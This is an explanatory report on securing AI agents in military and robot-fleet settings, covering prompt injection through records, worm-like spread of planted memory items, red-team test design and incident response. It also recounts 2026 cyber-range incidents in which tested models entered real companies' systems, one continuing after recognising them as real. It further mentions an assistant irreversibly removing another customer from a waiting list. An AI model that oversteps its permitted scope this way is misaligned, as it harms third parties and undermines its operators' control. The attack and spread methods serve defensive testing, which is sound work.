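Suppose a restricted compartment holds an intercepted call revealing that the enemy will shell a bridge at 14:00. An agent reads the call and writes "Avoid the bridge after 13:45" to a memory that every drone crew can read. If the enemy captures a crew's tablet and finds the warning, it may conclude that somebody is listening to its calls.

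Computer scientists worked out a rule for this in the 1970s. Each entry $d$ that an agent derives from sources $s_1, \dots, s_n$ takes the highest of their levels $L$ and all of their compartments $C$:

$$L(d) = \max_i L(s_i), \qquad C(d) = \bigcup_i C(s_i)$$

A person or agent may read an entry only with clearance for its level and approval for all of its compartments. If a warning about a bridge draws on an intercepted call, it keeps the call's compartment, so drone crews without approval for that compartment never see it.

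That protects the source, but it could get a crew killed. Labels also accumulate, because a summary inherits the labels of every record it draws on. If a summary draws on ten records and a crew independently has a 10% chance of lacking access to each, the chance that the crew can read the summary is only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. An agent that combines everything soon produces entries that almost nobody in the field can use.

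An officer therefore has to be able to release a reduced version. A fixed format with only a place, a time and "avoid" reveals less than free text, and the officer can hide the reason for the warning by including several other bridges. A language model can draft the release but should not approve it, because it may not recognise which detail would expose a source, and an attacker could place an instruction in one of the records telling it to include more.

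The agent that reads the compartments needs the same separation. If one agent serves two crews with different approvals, it should start each request with an empty context and search only the entries the requesting crew may read, because an instruction not to reveal the other entries is not enough.

### Orders in ordinary language

Freestone argues that natural language will remain a weak way to command machines even if the models improve. Freestone compares it with programming languages, in which each expression has one meaning and the programmer has to spell out everything the computer needs. Human language evolved for a mixture of cooperation and competition, so words can have several meanings, and listeners fill the gaps from shared knowledge.

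Armies already know that a vague order can lead to disaster. Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War as an example. Military training has since made language more like a programming language, with call signs, standard formats for orders and a rule that the receiver reads the message back. But soldiers still rely on a common background, so an order doesn't need to mention that they should avoid casualties.

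Agents add a second translation by turning a person's written or spoken order into code, a command to other software or a message to somebody else. The person's intention can get lost at this step. The agent also receives orders and outside information in the same form, which makes prompt injection possible. And armies cannot deter an agent from lying or disobeying by threatening it with court martial, as they can a soldier.

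Freestone therefore recommends limiting agents to low-stakes work such as summaries and translation. Under this recommendation, agents should not issue orders or communicate with other agents, and a person should approve any output that could lead to outside action. Agent Network and the Scout AI demonstration both exceed these limits.

There is also a good case for ordinary language. Freestone accepts that it is accessible and flexible, and that rigid formats lose these advantages. One operator could direct several drones without learning a control program for each. A fixed menu also cannot include every order a commander may need, such as following a stray horse because it might lead to a hidden camp. For the same reason, armies often state a purpose and leave the details to subordinates.

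I think the argument does not fully support its recommendations. It shows that no order in ordinary language can be completely unambiguous, but this is also true of orders to people. The practical comparison is between how often orders to machines and orders to people cause serious errors, and neither Freestone nor the companies provide those figures. Freestone responds that matching the human error rate would not be good enough, because machines lack the social ties that make people trustworthy.

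A combination of both approaches could keep much of the flexibility. Take the order "Watch the bridge and tell me if anything crosses". It leaves open which bridge the commander means, whether a cyclist counts and how low the drone may fly. The model can turn the order into a form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Observe |
| Place | Road bridge at the northern edge of the village |
| Report | Any vehicle, with a photograph |
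| Minimum height | 300 m |
| End | 18:00 |

The commander sees the form and notices that it leaves out people on foot. Soldiers call this check a back-brief, and Freestone recommends it as a minimum safeguard. After the correction, ordinary software checks the form against the drone's permissions. The observation form has no weapons field, so no wording of the order can add an attack. Freestone points out that a back-brief confirms only the intention and cannot guarantee that the agent will carry it out. It also takes time, which may be acceptable when a drone is observing a bridge for a day but not when a missile is approaching.

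### Human judgement over force

Human approval helps only if the person has time and independent evidence. Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets, averaged over the period from 1 February to his statement on 14 May, gives a rough workload of about 127 targets a day. If a proper review takes half an hour, that requires 64 hours of work a day, or eight people on eight-hour shifts. A large army can provide that many reviewers, so speed alone does not rule out careful decisions. But if all eight see only what the same system shows them, they may approve the same mistake.

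There is disagreement over how far the law should restrict autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, with limits on the rest. It argues that commanders who cannot predict a weapon's effects will struggle to protect civilians. Opponents of new rules have argued that existing law covers these weapons and that precise software might spare civilians whom a tired or frightened soldier would hit. Both arguments about civilians can be valid, because a weapon might be accurate on average and still fail badly in a situation its developers did not expect.

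Countries debated rules for autonomous weapons at a UN weapons conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The conference decides by consensus. It agreed to develop an instrument over two years but did not decide whether the instrument will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

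| Rule | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Binding, and applies to autonomous weapons |
| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Under development, legal status undecided |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Binding inside the department, which can change it |
| US "responsible AI" tenets of 2021 | Guidance, not binding |
| US Senate committee proposal on AI and autonomous weapons | Approved in committee, which does not make it law |

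Humanitarian law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. It does not say that a person must approve each shot. The US directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean approving each shot either. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a dispute over how to define autonomous weapons.

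The voluntary tenets have had mixed results. On 14 October, the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so this may improve. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

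The January strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A government has reason to think this if it expects its opponent to decide faster. If the opponent reasons the same way, both sides have less time to discover that an alarm was false. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, all five language models that played countries in simulated conflicts escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now old, and the simulated conflicts had no real consequences.

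Faster analysis can also slow a conflict down. If a commander has two hours to respond and agents cut the analysis from 90 minutes to 10, the time left to question the result grows from 30 minutes to 110. Whether commanders get to use that time depends on their orders, and under the January strategy, the department must measure how quickly its projects complete each operational cycle. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a political statement, with no means of checking whether either side complies.

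## Testing a group of agents and responding to a compromise

How well the protections described so far work depends on a fleet's models, message links and memory, so published results can't show whether they will work on a particular fleet. The operator has to test them by attacking the fleet under controlled conditions, and also prepare for a real attack that gets through. This section uses a warehouse with 200 robots as the example for both.

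### From one robot to the whole fleet

The tests start with one robot because a fault there is cheaper to find before the other 199 complicate the picture.

1. **Fix the unacceptable actions.** Each one should be an event that a log or a camera can confirm, such as "a robot enters a walkway while a person is in it". A phrase like "unsafe behaviour" lets the testers decide afterwards what counts. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, also puts objectives before test design in its guide for outside evaluators.
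2. **Test single agents.** The testers try the signs, notes, spoken orders and documents that an outsider could use. They also run the same jobs with no attack, because a robot that often fails anyway can make an attack look successful.
3. **Test pairs.** The testers plant a harmless marker in one robot's memory, for instance a note that a non-existent dock is closed, and let the robot work with a clean partner. The share of its questions that pass on the marker gives the transmission rate β. The average number of rounds before the robot loses the marker gives 1/γ, where γ is the recovery rate. An ordinary note may spread less than text written to copy itself, so the testers need both kinds.
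4. **Test the whole group.** It should have its real message links, its normal rate of exchange and a copy of the memory it uses, since an empty memory can behave differently. The marker should start in several places in turn, including a robot with many contacts, the planner and the shared store.
5. **Release in stages.** Ten robots might work for a few weeks before more join them. The operator decides beforehand which results would halt the release, and goes back to stage 2 whenever the supplier changes the model.

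Liu and colleagues recommend a similar progression for the equipment, from simulators to real sensors and then to a complete robot. For dangerous physical tests, they advise safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an emergency stop that works independently of the agent.

### Reading a clean result

Suppose the testers expose clean partners to the marker 100 times and it never passes. The true rate could still be above zero. If each exposure passes the marker with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean results is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

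$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 100, this is about 3%. The last column of the table uses the spread equation's condition that an infection dies out if β is at most 2γ.

| Clean exposures | β could still be | γ needed to prevent growth at that β |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

100 clean exposures are reassuring only if robots lose the hostile item at a rate of at least 1.5% per round. In the AgentWorm tests, no agent ever lost it. If robots never lose the item (γ = 0) and β = 3%, a fleet of 200 that passed the pair test could still go from one carrier to 100 in about 353 rounds, or 59 minutes if a round takes 10 seconds.

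The calculation also covers only the attacks the testers tried. Testers learn almost nothing about a differently worded text from a hundred exposures to the original, and an attacker can keep rewording until something works. One success in 100 raises the upper limit only from 3.0% to 4.7%, but it is much worse than that small increase implies, because the attacker can reuse the text that worked.

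Group tests also need repeating because an outbreak that starts with one carrier can die out by chance. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, this happens about a quarter of the time, so testers need three clean runs before the probability of getting them all by chance falls below 5%. With β = 0.3, about 63% of outbreaks die out by chance, and testers need seven clean runs.

### What to record

Four measures describe a group test:

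| Measure | What it tells the operator |
|---|---|
| Hops reached | Whether the item travels beyond the first robot's direct contacts |
| Share of robots affected, in each round | How fast it spreads, and whether it levels off |
| Unsafe actions carried out | The physical harm, counted from the list in stage 1 |
| Time to detection | How many robots carry the item before anybody responds |

The testers should count altered plans and completed actions separately. Suppose 100 attacks change the robot's plan 40 times and produce a forbidden movement 10 times. Liu and colleagues would report a success rate of 40% for planning and 10% for execution. The operator needs to know what stopped the other 30 altered plans. A speed limit in the controller will probably still work with a new model, but if the robot was too clumsy to finish the job, an upgrade may remove that protection.

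Testers evaluating a defence should measure false stops and how often the robot recovers after an intervention, as well as the lost work described earlier. These measures are needed because a robot that never moves would pass every attack test.

Current benchmarks don't provide most of this information. Only four of the 58 attacks in the survey by Liu and colleagues involve communication between agents, and the survey lists how far an infection spreads and how long recovery takes as subjects that still need research. Many of the tests also run in simulators, which often idealise message delays and safety stops. A good benchmark score is therefore more useful for choosing a model than for judging a fleet.

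### Tests that reached real companies

A test range is a closed environment where testers let agents carry out attacks. In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems through an unintended internet connection during such tests. The testing firm Irregular ran the environments, where the models' task was to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of data.

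| Developer | Intrusions | Organisations entered | Developer learned of it | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 3 | 23–24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| Meta | Date not public | 1 reported | Late July, according to Irregular | Early August |
| Google | May | 3 | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. In the most serious incident, the model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that this was wrong.

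The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by the testing firm Irregular. A source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. OpenAI disclosed separate incidents with Irregular.

In these events, which press reports called breakouts, the models went through a connection that was already open. ComplexDiscovery distinguishes escaping a closed range from acting outside the permitted scope, which can happen even when the range works as intended. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in a range where it had deliberately allowed internet access.

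The models did not reliably stop on their own. Of the three Claude models involved, the oldest continued after recognising that the systems were real. Another suspected they were real but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest did stop, though later than Anthropic wanted. In a statement quoted in Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Google said its model stopped in all three cases.

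Anthropic's earliest incidents went undetected for about three months, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first evidence, and plans to monitor test records continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously. Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, according to Semafor. CyberScoop quotes the company arguing that a full test of hacking skills needs some access, and promising new set-up rules. An expert quoted by The Record criticised Irregular's account because it lacked dates, the names of people responsible for the fixes, and criteria that outsiders could check. An operator who hires a testing firm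 can ask for all three in the contract.

A test on a robot fleet has to be isolated from the internet and from the radio network, cloud map, suppliers' servers and shared memory that working robots use. If testers plant a marker in memory that working robots read, they are attacking those robots for real. Before each test, an ordinary program on every machine can try to reach an outside address, and the test should start only if every attempt fails. The program should keep trying during the test. Testers also need to check whether the names they invent are already in use, because in the Google case and one of Anthropic's, a fictional company had the same name as a real one.

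The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that agents kept in separate closed environments but connected through email or shared documents provide everything a worm needs to spread.

### How much time the operator has

Suppose one of the 200 robots becomes a carrier, with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1 as before. If the robots exchange information every 10 seconds, the spread equation gives the following averages:

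| Time since the first carrier | Carriers |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 10 |
| 3 minutes | 29 |
| 4 minutes | 64 |
| 5 minutes | 100 |

The infection reaches 20 robots after about 16 rounds, in under three minutes, and 49 robots a minute later. A supervisor who first has to read an alert, call a colleague and find the right screen will probably act too late, so software has to act first and a person can review its action afterwards.

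When software cuts links automatically, a false alarm can disconnect a robot that isn't compromised. A monitor that checks every robot in every round makes 576,000 checks in an eight-hour shift, so a false alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 58 false alarms. One alarm should therefore isolate only the robot concerned, and the software might cut every link only when three robots trigger alarms within the same minute. If false alarms are independent, that happens by chance about once in eight shifts. In the example, the item takes about a minute to reach three robots, so this rule delays a full cut by at least that long. It also fails against silent carriers unless the monitor examines what robots store and send, as well as how they behave.

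### The response, step by step

To detect a compromise, the monitor needs records that the agents can't change. It should report which robot raised the alarm and everything that robot has sent since its last clean check, because those messages show where to look next.

**Cutting the links** between agents means blocking access to the shared store as well as direct messages. The operator's command channel should be separate and stay open. Cutting the links stops the spread, but it may also stop recovery if agents lose a hostile item only when new items replace it, as in *Agent Smith*. The recovery rate γ may then fall to zero, leaving the hostile item in the agents that already carry it.

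**The machines move to their safe state.** Each machine must be able to do this after the links go down. If a machine relies on the network for its stop command, the command must be sent before the links are cut. Local safety systems, such as emergency braking, don't wait for any of these steps.

Before restarting a compromised agent or restoring its memory, the operator copies the memory, messages, commands, sensor logs and model version to storage that the agents can't reach. Restarting the agent can erase the text it was working with, and restoring its memory can overwrite any hostile entry in it. Copying may take longer than production managers want, but without a copy nobody may be able to find out how the attacker got in.

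The operator restores the agents' memory by rolling it back and removing derived entries, as described earlier. The operator also replaces any passwords and keys the agents could read, and removes the sign, email or document that started the outbreak, because any robot that reads it can start another.

**Agents rejoin the group one by one.** Before rejoining, each robot puts a series of questions to an isolated test partner with a clean memory. With β = 0.6, a robot that still carries the item has a 40% chance of passing one exchange unnoticed and a 2.6% chance ($0.4^4$) of passing four. If the restoration failed on all 20 carriers, the chance that at least one passes all four unnoticed is about 40%. Ten exchanges per robot reduce that chance to 0.2%.

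Testing each robot with ten exchanges takes 100 seconds, so testing 200 robots one at a time takes about five and a half hours. Ten test stations reduce this to just over half an hour. The questions must cover the subject of the false entry, such as aisle 7 in the earlier example. The operator should let the first readmitted robots work together for a while before adding the rest, in case the infection depends on a combination of agents that the pair test doesn't include.

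A drill should include all of these steps and use a harmless marker. It should involve the staff of an ordinary night shift, without advance notice, and measure how long they take.

### The 2026 guidance from CISA, NSA and partners

Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, at the end of April 2026 (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; announced in CISA, 2026, and NSA, 2026). The agencies wrote it for IT environments and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which excludes much of what a robot fleet or a military unit does.

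| Subject | What the agencies recommend | What a fleet operator has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Simulated attacks with several agents, or deliberately caused faults | Measures of spread, number of trials, pass marks |
| Release | Phases with gradually increasing access and autonomy | The results that allow or halt the next phase |
| Identity | Separate keys for each agent, and a register compared with the agents actually running | A way to cancel keys on machines without a connection |
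| Records | One log of all exchanges between agents, which agents can't write to | Copying memory before a restart |
| Response | Tested procedures to detect, contain and recover | The order of cuts, and tests for readmission |

The agencies warn that one compromised agent in a group can spread false information and hostile plans to the others, and that this spread can be hard to contain. But they give no method for estimating how fast it happens, so readers have no basis for deciding whether a person would have time to respond.

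Two of the agencies' recommendations need care when applied to a fleet. The agencies suggest that redundant agents validate each other's outputs, but this adds little if all the agents run the same model and make the same mistakes. They also want agents to stop and ask a person in uncertain cases. That suits office software, but it can cause problems when many cars do it at once, as the San Francisco power cut showed. The agencies partly allow for this by also recommending that agents keep some functions when others fail.

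Their emphasis on reversible actions applies everywhere. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place, and then couldn't undo the change. A fleet operator can mark the irreversible actions on the list from stage 1 and require a person's approval for them.

### Who must be told

The joint guidance contains a contact line for reporting incidents, but any duty to report and any deadline come from laws and contracts. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, operators in listed sectors must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The Cyber Resilience Act sets the same deadlines for manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities.

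The incidents at the AI developers show how much discretion companies otherwise have. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after it identified all the incidents, and published its account three days after that. Google informed the three organisations and the federal authorities but, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), made the matter public only after questions from The Wall Street Journal. Google argued that the event did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped. In an August letter about these tests, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

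Some people need a warning sooner than legal deadlines require. Staff near the machines should hear first. If a contractor's robots read the same data store, their operator needs an automatic alert as soon as the links are cut, because half of a fleet of 200 could be carrying the attack within five minutes. The model's supplier and the owners of any outside systems the agents reached should hear next, since the same attack may be working elsewhere.
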